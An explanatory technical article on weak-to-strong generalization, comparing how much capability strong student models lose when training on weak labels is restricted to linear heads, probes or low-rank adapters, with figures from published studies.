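# How much capability a strong AI model loses when its training on weak supervision is restricted

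## What does it mean to restrict a strong student, and why do it?

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine-learning model on labels from a less capable model or from a person. AI safety researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect with AI systems that outperform people. Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely through human ratings of their answers, which works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can reliably rate a million lines of complicated code, so ratings of it will contain mistakes, and a model trained on them may learn those mistakes.

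One proposed defence is to let the capable model change very little during this training. If most of the model stays fixed, it has little capacity to learn its supervisor's errors or anything else, which is why the restriction also reduces the model's capability.

### The set-up

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran what is now the standard experiment. They replaced the human with a small language model and measured what a much larger one could learn from it. For their text tasks, they turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions and split each dataset's training examples in half. They trained the small model, called the weak supervisor, on the first half with correct labels, then had it answer the second half. Its answers, including the wrong ones, are the weak labels. Next they trained the strong student, a large model already pretrained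 to predict text on a very large corpus, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well the student could have done. The main experiments used full fine-tuning, in which training can change every weight (adjustable number) in the network.

The usual score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

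The ceiling is the large model's performance after training on correct labels, and all three terms are measured on held-out examples with correct answers. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. In an image-recognition version of the experiment, the supervisor (AlexNet, a network from 2012) classified 56.6% of pictures correctly, the student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42. On the text tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

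The question about restriction started with these 2023 experiments. Their models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current models, but researchers still use the set-up. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used it to test whether AI agents could do alignment research, with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and got a PGR of 0.23 on a chat-preference task. Nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude reached 0.97 in five more days. A companion article, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but that a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, brought no statistically significant gain. The gap can therefore nearly close on a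 small benchmark, but it is unclear how far that result generalizes.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Surprisingly, a student can sometimes do better than the labels it trains on. Burns and colleagues explain this by pretraining. A model that can write complicated code presumably already represents whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to elicit (draw out) that knowledge rather than teach a new capability. The case for restriction depends on this elicitation premise. Burns and colleagues suggest that eliciting a concept should not require changing the model very much. If so, a student restricted to small changes can still change as much as it needs to.

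There is decent evidence for part of this. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining, and it rose along with the degree to which the model encoded concepts as simple directions in its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). The model apparently has to acquire the knowledge during pretraining first, but these results don't settle whether a small change is then enough to bring it out.

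A student also has to be bad at fitting its supervisor's errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a simple case. Suppose the supervisor labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, errors included. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence encoder does better than the supervisor. In the encoder's representation, a review with a wrong label tends to have many neighbours with right ones, so the classifier cannot match the wrong label without also mislabelling many of those neighbours.

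### Why it may copy the errors instead

The training objective rewards the student for copying its supervisor. With unlimited weak labels and enough capacity, the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large study of language models that learn from other models' outputs, found roughly this pattern. A bigger student beats its teacher only while the teacher-labelled data is limited, and with enough data it ends up matching the teacher.

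Burns and colleagues saw the beginnings of this within a single pass through the data. Where the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on correct answers often rose and then fell as training went on. On the text tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR compared with the end of training. (Nobody could do this in practice, since finding the best moment takes the correct labels.)

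How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of errors. In one synthetic test, Burns and colleagues built a linear student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor's labels. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student did much better than its labels. In another test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, which makes copying trivial, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

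In the ordinary text experiments, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did. Those students had no particular practice at imitating small language models, whereas pretraining on human text gives a model a great deal of practice at imitating people. Burns and colleagues therefore expect copying to be a bigger problem with human supervisors than their results suggest.

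### The restrictions, from tightest to loosest

A restriction limits how far the weak labels can move the student. The ones in common use are:

- Prompting only. Every weight stays frozen. The weak labels enter, if at all, as worked examples in the text that the model processes before the question.
- Head only. Everything stays frozen except the head, a small output layer, usually linear, that turns the model's activations into an answer. Researchers also call this a linear probe.
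- A low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts a small set of added ones.
- Full training with a penalty or an early stop. Nothing is frozen, but an extra training cost or a short schedule keeps the model near its starting point.

LoRA, as described in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + (α/r)BA. Here α is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank, the inner dimension of B and A, which sets how many independent directions of change the layer has. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead, or 0.4% as many.

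The penalty can take several forms. A common one is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The student then minimises

misfit to the weak labels + β × KL(student's outputs, starting model's outputs)

and a large β means that it barely moves.

Studies of fine-tuning often include several of these. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026), for instance, uses small Llama and Qwen models to compare full fine-tuning, LoRA at ranks from 4 to 64, and training only a head. The list is only roughly in order of severity. A very heavy penalty can keep a model closer to its starting point than a high-rank adapter would. Prompting is hard to rank because it changes no weights but does change the input to every layer, whereas a head on the final layer can only recombine what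 that layer already computes. Burns and colleagues found that, for their largest models, five worked examples in the prompt rivalled full fine-tuning on many text tasks when both used correct labels.

Theorists have found reasons to expect some restriction to help. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, a student with a suitable penalty can outperform a teacher trained with too small a penalty. Other work supports stopping early. For example, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small image-style networks and finds that with abundant data the student corrects wrong labels early in training and can then get worse. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) say the general condition is that the constraint must be tight enough to keep the student from learning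 the teacher's error and loose enough to let it learn the target. In their linear models, a limited supply of weak labels can be a sufficient constraint by itself, with no penalty and no frozen layers.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the 2023 experiment on open models, gives a more intuitive interpretation. The weak labels are better evidence of the supervisor's habits than of the truth, but the pretrained student already tends towards the truth, and a restriction gives that starting point more weight. This seems right but incomplete, and it implies that a restriction can help only where the starting point is good.

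Restricting the student has had unimpressive results in practice since the earliest tests. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training) to keep students from imitating the weak labels. None of these methods produced a significant improvement, though they had not been tuned carefully. Burns and colleagues also noted that restriction could matter more where the student is good at fitting the supervisor's errors.

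### Two ceilings and two losses

Restricting a student lowers the best result it could possibly reach, so there are two ceilings to keep apart. The full ceiling is the student's performance after full fine-tuning on correct labels. The restricted ceiling is its performance on correct labels when only the permitted part may train. The student's total shortfall then splits in two:

full ceiling − student = (full ceiling − restricted ceiling) + (restricted ceiling − student)

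The gap between the unrestricted and restricted ceilings is the capacity loss, which occurs even if every label is correct. The gap between the restricted ceiling and the student's performance is the supervision loss, which wrong labels cause when training is restricted in this way.

If the full ceiling is 82% accuracy, the restricted ceiling is 72% and a student scores 70%, the capacity loss is 10 points and the supervision loss is 2. (The two ceilings are averages that Burns and colleagues measured on a set of text tasks, for full fine-tuning and for heads; the 70% is invented.) The student looks excellent relative to the restricted ceiling, and a PGR that used that ceiling would reflect only the 2-point loss. But the student is still 12 points below what the model can do, and perfect labels would recover only 2 of those points under the same restriction. Full fine-tuning on the same weak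 labels would be better unless its supervision loss exceeded 12 points.

The capacity loss is easy to overlook, as the image experiment shows. Both the student and its ceiling were heads on a frozen network, so the ceiling of 74.9% is itself restricted. The 10.7-point gap between them is all supervision loss, and nobody measured how much higher accuracy would have been with full fine-tuning.

With accuracy scores the split is just bookkeeping, true by definition. For a linear head under squared error, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive something stronger. Let f be the correct answers as a function of the input and e the supervisor's error, so that the weak labels are f + e. With unlimited data and no penalty, training gives the head the closest function to the labels that it can express. Any function divides into a part the head can express (call it f₁ or e₁) and a perpendicular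 remainder that it cannot (f₂ or e₂). The student therefore learns f₁ + e₁. It misses the truth by e₁ − f₂, and because the two pieces are perpendicular their squares simply add:

student's squared error = ‖f₂‖² + ‖e₁‖²

If the full ceiling is a perfect score, the student's squared error is the sum of two losses. The capacity loss, ‖f₂‖², comes from the part of the truth that the head cannot express, and the supervision loss, ‖e₁‖², comes from the part of the supervisor's error that the head can reproduce. The supervisor's own squared error is ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖², so the student beats its supervisor exactly when ‖e₂‖² is larger than ‖f₂‖², meaning that the restriction removes more error than truth.

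A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine whether the restriction helps. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and differ only in where the large part of that error lies. The student's error is 3 when that part lies outside what the student can express, and 6 when it lies within. The two losses simply add only for this kind of head. Under a penalty they interact, and errors in the labels can partly cancel the distortion from the penalty, so a student may even do better on weak labels than on correct ones.

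## How much is lost when only the final layer is trained?

With correct labels, training only a linear head on a model's last activations tends to give scores roughly 3 to 10 percentage points below those from full fine-tuning, at least on ordinary text-classification tasks. The gap shrinks if the head uses activations from several layers or from a well-chosen prompt. When the test data differ a lot from the training data, training only the head sometimes gives higher scores than full fine-tuning.

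### What a linear head can compute

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear head multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, the threshold is a flat surface that divides the space of possible activations into a yes side and a no side. Training only the head moves this surface and leaves the activations as they were after pretraining.

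The standard example of a task that defeats a linear head is XOR ("exclusive or"), which asks whether exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose the activations carry only the two bits, a and b, and all four combinations are equally common. The head answers yes when

w₁a + w₂b + c > 0

To get every case right, the head needs c ≤ 0 (both bits are 0), w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0 (one bit is 1), and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 (both bits are 1). Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, so no weights satisfy all four. The head can still get three of the four cases right, for instance by answering yes whenever at least one bit is 1, so its best possible accuracy is 75%. Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a head, does worse. It sets both weights to zero and gives every example a probability of 50%, because neither bit alone predicts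 the answer.

One trained hidden layer is enough for 100% accuracy. Let h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). Then h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and 0 otherwise.

This limit depends on the activations as well as on the head. If an earlier layer had computed the product ab and stored it as a third number, a linear head could use a + b − 2ab and make no mistakes. Large language models seem to store many such combinations, including some with no obvious use. XOR may therefore not be hard in practice, and how much a head loses on real tasks has to be measured.

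### The ten-point gap

Burns and colleagues measured this loss on a subset of their text tasks. With correct labels, training only the final layer (the head) gave an average accuracy of 72%, and full fine-tuning gave 82%. Guessing gets 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the heads kept 22 of the 32 points that full fine-tuning gained over guessing. Burns and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model's final activations don't represent most of these tasks in a completely linear way. They tested only the final activations, just before the model converts them into word predictions, and heads trained on other layers' activations might have done better.

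They also fine-tuned the whole model on weak labels, then froze it and trained a head on correct labels. This reached 78%. The 72% result came from the same kind of head and labels, so only the rest of the network differs. Changes inside the network therefore recovered six of the ten missing points, even though the labels that drove those changes were full of errors. Adaptation itself makes the concept linearly readable, presumably because even bad labels identify the task well enough for training to bring the relevant information to the final layer.

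The 78% comes from a head trained on correct labels, which nobody would have for a task that people can't judge, so it is not a weak-to-strong result. Students trained only on weak labels scored noticeably lower, so some of their shortfall must come from how the last step turns a fairly good representation into answers. Burns and colleagues suggest exploiting this by first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept linear, then using simpler methods to find a good head. That might work, but the fine-tuning lets the weak labels change every weight, which removes the protection that freezing the model was supposed to provide.

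### Heads trained on weak labels

Testing whether freezing the model protects it requires training heads on weak labels. Burns and colleagues did this by repeating their main experiment with both the supervisor and the student frozen and a new head on each. The trends looked similar to those from full fine-tuning, but accuracy was lower. They valued these runs mostly as a way to screen ideas with little compute. An extra reward for confident answers and a chain of intermediate-sized supervisors first showed promise in these runs and later helped in some full fine-tuning experiments.

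There is little sign that the head-only students made up for any of their disadvantage, as they might have if freezing gave strong protection. The test is confounded, though, because the supervisors were also head-only and so probably gave worse labels than the fine-tuned supervisors in the main experiment.

EleutherAI made a more direct comparison in its replication, where Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) supervised Llama 3 8B. It took activations from layer 16 of Llama's 32 and trained two kinds of probe on the weak labels. One was logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which gives a new example the average label of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. A heavier penalty or more neighbours restricts the probe more.

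The probes did worse than the ordinary student on many of the 21 datasets and better on a few. Some scores were so low that EleutherAI cut them off its chart. Tightening the restriction didn't help much. As the number of neighbours rose above 50, the nearest-neighbour probe got steadily worse on most datasets and gradually better on a few. On the datasets where logistic regression worked at all, it did best near the penalty EleutherAI had already chosen. Middle layers worked slightly better than early or late ones, but no combination of settings was clearly better than the original.

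EleutherAI also tried two ways of using the probes to clean the weak labels, and both did worse than ordinary training. One dropped the 10% of training examples on which the probe and the supervisor disagreed most. The other trained the student on the probe's labels instead of the supervisor's.

These results are evidence against the idea that a simple classifier on frozen activations will filter out a supervisor's errors. They don't show how much of the damage came from reduced capacity, because the probes were trained only on weak labels. The "ordinary" student was also a rank-8 LoRA rather than a fully fine-tuned model, so the experiment compares a tight restriction with a looser one. The probes' shortfall against full fine-tuning could be larger or smaller than their shortfall against the LoRA student.

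### Better use of frozen activations

A head on the last layer is a crude way to get information out of a model, so some of the ten-point gap may reflect the choice of activations. The most detailed evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), which compared several heads with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, an older text encoder. The comparison covered 11 datasets that were also used to develop the method and 6 held-out datasets. All the labels were correct, and the entries below are average accuracies in percent.

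| What trains | 11 development datasets, 512 labels | Same, up to 8,192 labels | 6 held-back datasets, 512 labels | Same, 8,192 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head on the last layer | 87.2 | 91.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Head on the last layer, with a prompt | 90.1 | 92.5 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| Head on the top 12 layers | 89.7 | 93.0 | 63.5 | 70.3 |
| Head on the top 12 layers, with 16 prompts | 92.5 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
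| Whole model | 93.2 | 94.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 |

The plain last-layer head starts 6 or 7 points behind. With 512 labels on the development datasets, it does no better than the frozen model's own word predictions, which reach 87.4% without a head. More labels narrow the gap, so a figure for a head's capacity loss means little without the number of labels used.

The prompt makes a large difference. It is a short sentence with a blank, such as "It was ___", attached to a film review. To fill the blank, the model has to work out a verdict on the film, and the activations at the blank then contain that verdict. On the held-back datasets with 512 labels, adding the prompt recovers almost 6 of the 7 missing points, whereas adding 11 more layers without a prompt recovers half a point. Much of the capability that a frozen model seems to lack may be missing only because the model was not made to perform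 the relevant computation before the head is applied.

Uddin and colleagues chose automatically among 113 candidate heads, some of them nonlinear, using 216 sets of activations for each text. This method matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on the development datasets and stayed within about half a point of it on average on the held-back ones, but it needs 17 passes through the model for every prediction. When they instead fine-tuned every weight through a prompt rather than a new output layer, the result beat their best frozen method by 1.3 points on the held-back datasets with 8,192 labels. They guess, but did not test, that this gap comes from the part of fine-tuning that changes the representation itself. Results also varied between tasks. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, every form of training inside the model beat the frozen method once there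 were at least 512 labels.

In newer models, too, performance depends on how the head gets its information. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained classifiers on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B to detect toxic prompts and measured their F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A linear head on activations pooled by a fixed rule (the average or the maximum over tokens and layers) scored 73.5. A small gate that learned how much weight to give each token and layer raised this to 80.5, and a larger attention module raised it to 84.5. The three methods ranked in the same order on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. A separate classifier with 780 million parameters scored 82.2. Meyoyan and Del Corro did not fine-tune the Llama model itself, so it is unknown how much performance is still lost by keeping it frozen.

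Nonlinearity alone seems to matter less, despite the XOR example. Using the same activations on a test set of harmful prompts, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports scores of 86.9 for a linear probe with about 5,400 weights and 88.2 for a small neural network with 1.4 million. Meyoyan and Del Corro gained almost 6 points on a related benchmark by learning which activations to use. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the results for RoBERTa.

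No single choice of token is always best. In EleutherAI's *attention probes*, averaging activations over all tokens beat using the last token on one collection of datasets and lost on another. Likewise in vision, *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard linear probes can underrate a model whose pretraining favours local features over a summary of the whole image. The 72% that Burns and colleagues measured is therefore best understood as the upper limit for one fairly basic head.

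Under weak supervision, a more flexible head can also learn more of the supervisor's mistakes. In Li and Cai's formula, giving the head more activations can only reduce the capacity loss and increase the supervision loss. The largest attention module in Meyoyan and Del Corro's experiments has about 35 million trainable weights, as many as rank-8 adapters on more than 500 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Some of the nonlinear heads that Uddin and colleagues used could in principle fit almost any pattern in the labels. The base model is still frozen in both cases, but that alone no longer prevents a student from learning its supervisor's mistakes. Both experiments used ordinary training labels, so how much protection would remain under weak supervision is an open question.

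Retraining a whole transformer layer allows more than training a linear head, because the layer has its own attention and hidden units and can compute new functions of the activations it receives. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared linear probes, partial retraining and full training on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The task was to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. The best linear probes on the largest model performed about as well as fully trained models that needed 2% to 9% as much compute to run. Retraining only the largest model's last layer did about as well as a fully trained model that needed 25% as much compute to run, and came close to full training of the largest model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

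On this task, most of the capacity loss came from having only a linear head, and one trainable layer recovered nearly all of it. The same may not hold for tasks that need many steps of computation.

### When a head beats full fine-tuning

The best argument for training only the final layer, or head, is that it can work better on data unlike the training data, even when the training labels are correct. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trained image models on correct labels. On new images of the same kind as the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and heads 82.9%. On ten test sets with a different kind of image, heads averaged 66.2% and full fine-tuning 59.3%. The gap was much larger when models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, paintings and clip art of the same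 objects, where heads got 79.7% and fully fine-tuned models 55.5%. Without that extreme case, heads still lead by 5 points on average.

The capacity loss on these shifted tests is therefore about −7 points. Full fine-tuning can represent everything that a head can, and more, but it ends up at a solution that works less well on unfamiliar inputs.

Kumar and colleagues explain this with a small linear network that computes vᵀBx, where x is the input, B turns it into features and v is the head. Full fine-tuning usually starts with good features and a random head, and adjusts both at once. Each training example changes B only along the direction of that example's input, so Bu stays the same for any input direction u that never occurs in the training data. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the altered features of the training examples. For an input from an unfamiliar direction, the new head is applied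 to old features that no longer match it. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

Freezing B avoids this mismatch. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in this linear setting, as the pretrained features approach perfection, the head's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's. Stopping fine-tuning early doesn't solve the problem. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the best stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

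The advantage of training only the final layer depends on good pretrained features and a large shift in the data. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model on an animal-classification task, fine-tuning was more accurate on both familiar data (96% vs. 92%) and shifted data (71% vs. 66%). Fine-tuning was also more accurate (92.3% vs. 82.7%) on a test set built to closely resemble the training images.

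This could matter for weak supervision, because people would probably label the problems they understand and then use the student on harder ones. That is a shift too, although hardly the same as going from sketches to photographs. Freezing the features may not be necessary to get the benefit, however. Kumar and colleagues also trained a head first and then fine-tuned the whole network from there. Since the head already suited the features, the features moved far less, and this two-step method beat both alternatives on average, with 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data. (Burns and colleagues got no improvement from it with weak labels.)

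Evidence from recent language models is mixed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on data from other sources. The best probes, which combined information from all tokens, ranked conversations about as well as fully fine-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, doing better than Gemma-3-12B but worse than Llama-3.1-8B. A probe on the last token alone did consistently badly. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language-model classifier. McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model, so the probes drew on a much larger model than the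 fully fine-tuned models they were compared with.

Simple heads can also generalise poorly. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on a different safety dataset and tested on the same toxic prompts as before, the most restricted classifier, the pooled linear head, lost the most, falling from 73.5 to 53.3. The large attention module fell from 84.5 to 72.9. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash generalised badly from short prompts to long ones. Averaging over a long document can hide a few harmful tokens, and probes that used the highest-scoring tokens did better. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with prompted models but not with fine-tuned ones, so their results show that heads can fail when the data shifts, but not that full fine-tuning would do better.

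Cunningham and colleagues made the closest modern equivalent of Kumar and colleagues' comparison, since they fully trained the same large model that they probed and tested on kinds of attack missing from the training data. The linear probes did clearly worse than full training. The model with one retrained layer fitted the training distribution much less closely than fully trained models with similar test results, which is roughly what a useful restriction should do.

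In the theory, full fine-tuning distorts features because they change while a randomly initialized head is being fitted. This may be less of a problem here. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers to complete a sentence with "harmful" or "not", so they could start from the language model's own output layer, which already suited its features. If this explanation is right, full fine-tuning can get much of the advantage of training only the head on unfamiliar data just by starting from a suitable output layer.

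## How much is lost when only small adapters are trained?

A model often loses little or no capability when only a small adapter is trained. In supervised training on datasets of ordinary size, LoRA can match full fine-tuning if it modifies the right layers and has a suitable learning rate. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter can match full fine-tuning. LoRA falls behind when the data contain more new information than the adapter can absorb, and possibly when the model has to learn a long procedure with many branches.

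### How an adapter changes a model

Unlike a head, an adapter changes the activations inside the network. LoRA adds (α/r)BA to each frozen weight matrix W that it modifies. A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, developers can replace W with W + (α/r)BA, which leaves the model no larger or slower than the original.

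If W has d_in columns and d_out rows, a rank-r adapter has r(d_in + d_out) trainable numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 at rank 1 (0.05% of the 16.8 million in W) and 1,048,576 at rank 128 (6.25%). At rank 2,048, the adapter would have as many numbers as W. Adapters usually cover many matrices, so a rank-1 adapter for all of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable numbers.

At rank 1, an adapter can only shift a layer's output along one direction, by an amount that depends on one weighted sum of the input. The combined effect across layers can still be complicated, because a model has dozens of them with nonlinear steps in between. Theorems about what LoRA can express have to take this depth into account.

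An adapter can do worse than full fine-tuning because the necessary change doesn't fit into r directions per matrix, because the adapter has too few parameters to store what the data contain, or because training fails to find a good adapter that exists. A training failure looks the same as a capacity limit in the results, but better training settings can fix the failure.

### Supervised training on ordinary datasets

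*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of what the model already knew. The shortfall in learning is clearest on very large datasets that resemble pretraining data.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, made a more systematic comparison. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. For every condition, they tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

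The measure was log loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the correct next token. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss could still fall after that, but further progress took more training.

The loss from an adapter's limited capacity depends on when training stops. A low-rank adapter may have no loss after a thousand steps and a noticeable one after ten thousand, so a single "restricted ceiling" for a given rank is a simplification.

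The choice of matrices also matters. A transformer layer has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward (MLP) matrices, which transform each token's activations separately. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, even at similar sizes. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones didn't improve results further.

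Thinking Machines Lab found that, on a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples per training step) grew. A higher rank didn't remove this gap. The likely reason for the gap is that training the product BA is harder than training W directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so this disadvantage is mostly avoidable.

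Very large datasets may be less of a problem than the 2024 result suggested. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining several models on web pages collected after the models' knowledge cutoffs, then asked them about recent news. Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score on these questions rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with full training. With LoRA, it reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256, which is 73% and 89% of that gain. The remaining gaps are small, given that training this model again changed its score by 0.015.

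This tests an adapter's capacity less than the billions of training tokens suggest. About 60–70% of the URLs in the new web data had appeared in earlier crawls, and the questions probably depend on only a small part of the text. An adapter could answer the questions well without storing most of the new information.

### How much can an adapter store?

Thinking Machines Lab suggests a rough way to predict when an adapter will run out of capacity. A neural network can store about 2 bits per trainable number, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. By this estimate, a rank-128 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 350 million trainable numbers, could memorise about 700 million tokens. Most training needs less capacity, because learning a general pattern takes fewer bits than memorising every example.

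Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters' storage capacity directly. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model that can encode one in 100 bits must have memorised the other 604. They added sequences until the total memorised stopped growing.

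On a tiny model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trainable weight, while LoRA stored 3.40 at rank 16 and 2.39 at rank 1. The rank-16 adapter stored about 670,000 bits in total, compared with 8.7 million for the full model, mostly because it has far fewer trainable weights.

MLP adapters again stored more than attention adapters of the same size, at 3.06 bits per number against 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the figures were 2.27 and 0.53. The frozen model's knowledge mattered surprisingly little, since an adapter on a randomly initialised network stored at least as much as one on a pretrained network, once training could also adjust a single number that scales the outputs. An adapter's capacity to memorise is therefore quite separate from whether the model has useful knowledge to elicit.

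These figures are lower bounds, because storage was still rising slowly when training ended. If adapters on larger models also store 2 bits per number, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

Adapters can seem full long before they reach such limits. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on invented phone numbers and false facts (such as Paris being in Italy), using adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024. At each rank, recall held up until the material reached a certain size and then dropped sharply. Higher-rank adapters could store more before recall dropped, but even the largest sets had only 20,000 tokens.

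A simple calculation suggests the adapters had enough storage. Twenty thousand tokens hold perhaps a thousand phone-book entries, and a ten-digit number carries 33 bits, so the phone numbers total about 33,000 bits. Even a rank-2 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has over 5 million trainable parameters. Back and colleagues trained every adapter for 1,500 steps of eight examples, and the small ones probably needed longer training or different settings. They didn't include a full fine-tuning baseline, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty was specific to LoRA.

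The two studies also disagree about how adapter rank affects the amount stored per trainable parameter. Back and colleagues found that it peaked at about rank 4, while Tan and colleagues found that it rose with rank. The 20,000-token maximum could explain this, since it left no way to measure how much more a large adapter could hold.

### Multi-step procedures

The strongest evidence against LoRA comes from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They wrote flowcharts for three customer-service jobs: booking travel, fixing problems with Zoom, and handling insurance claims. The travel and Zoom flowcharts have 14 steps each, and the insurance one has 55, with 2,381 possible routes through it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn routes into thousands of sample conversations, then trained smaller models on those conversations without showing them the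 flowcharts.

Each trained model then handled 200 simulated customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers and scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and GPT-4.1 scored them again with the same instructions. The scores for task success, meaning that the model followed the procedure correctly to a suitable end, were:

| Procedure and model | Judge | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
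| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel, Qwen2.5 3B | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Zoom, Qwen3-8B | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance, Qwen3-8B | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

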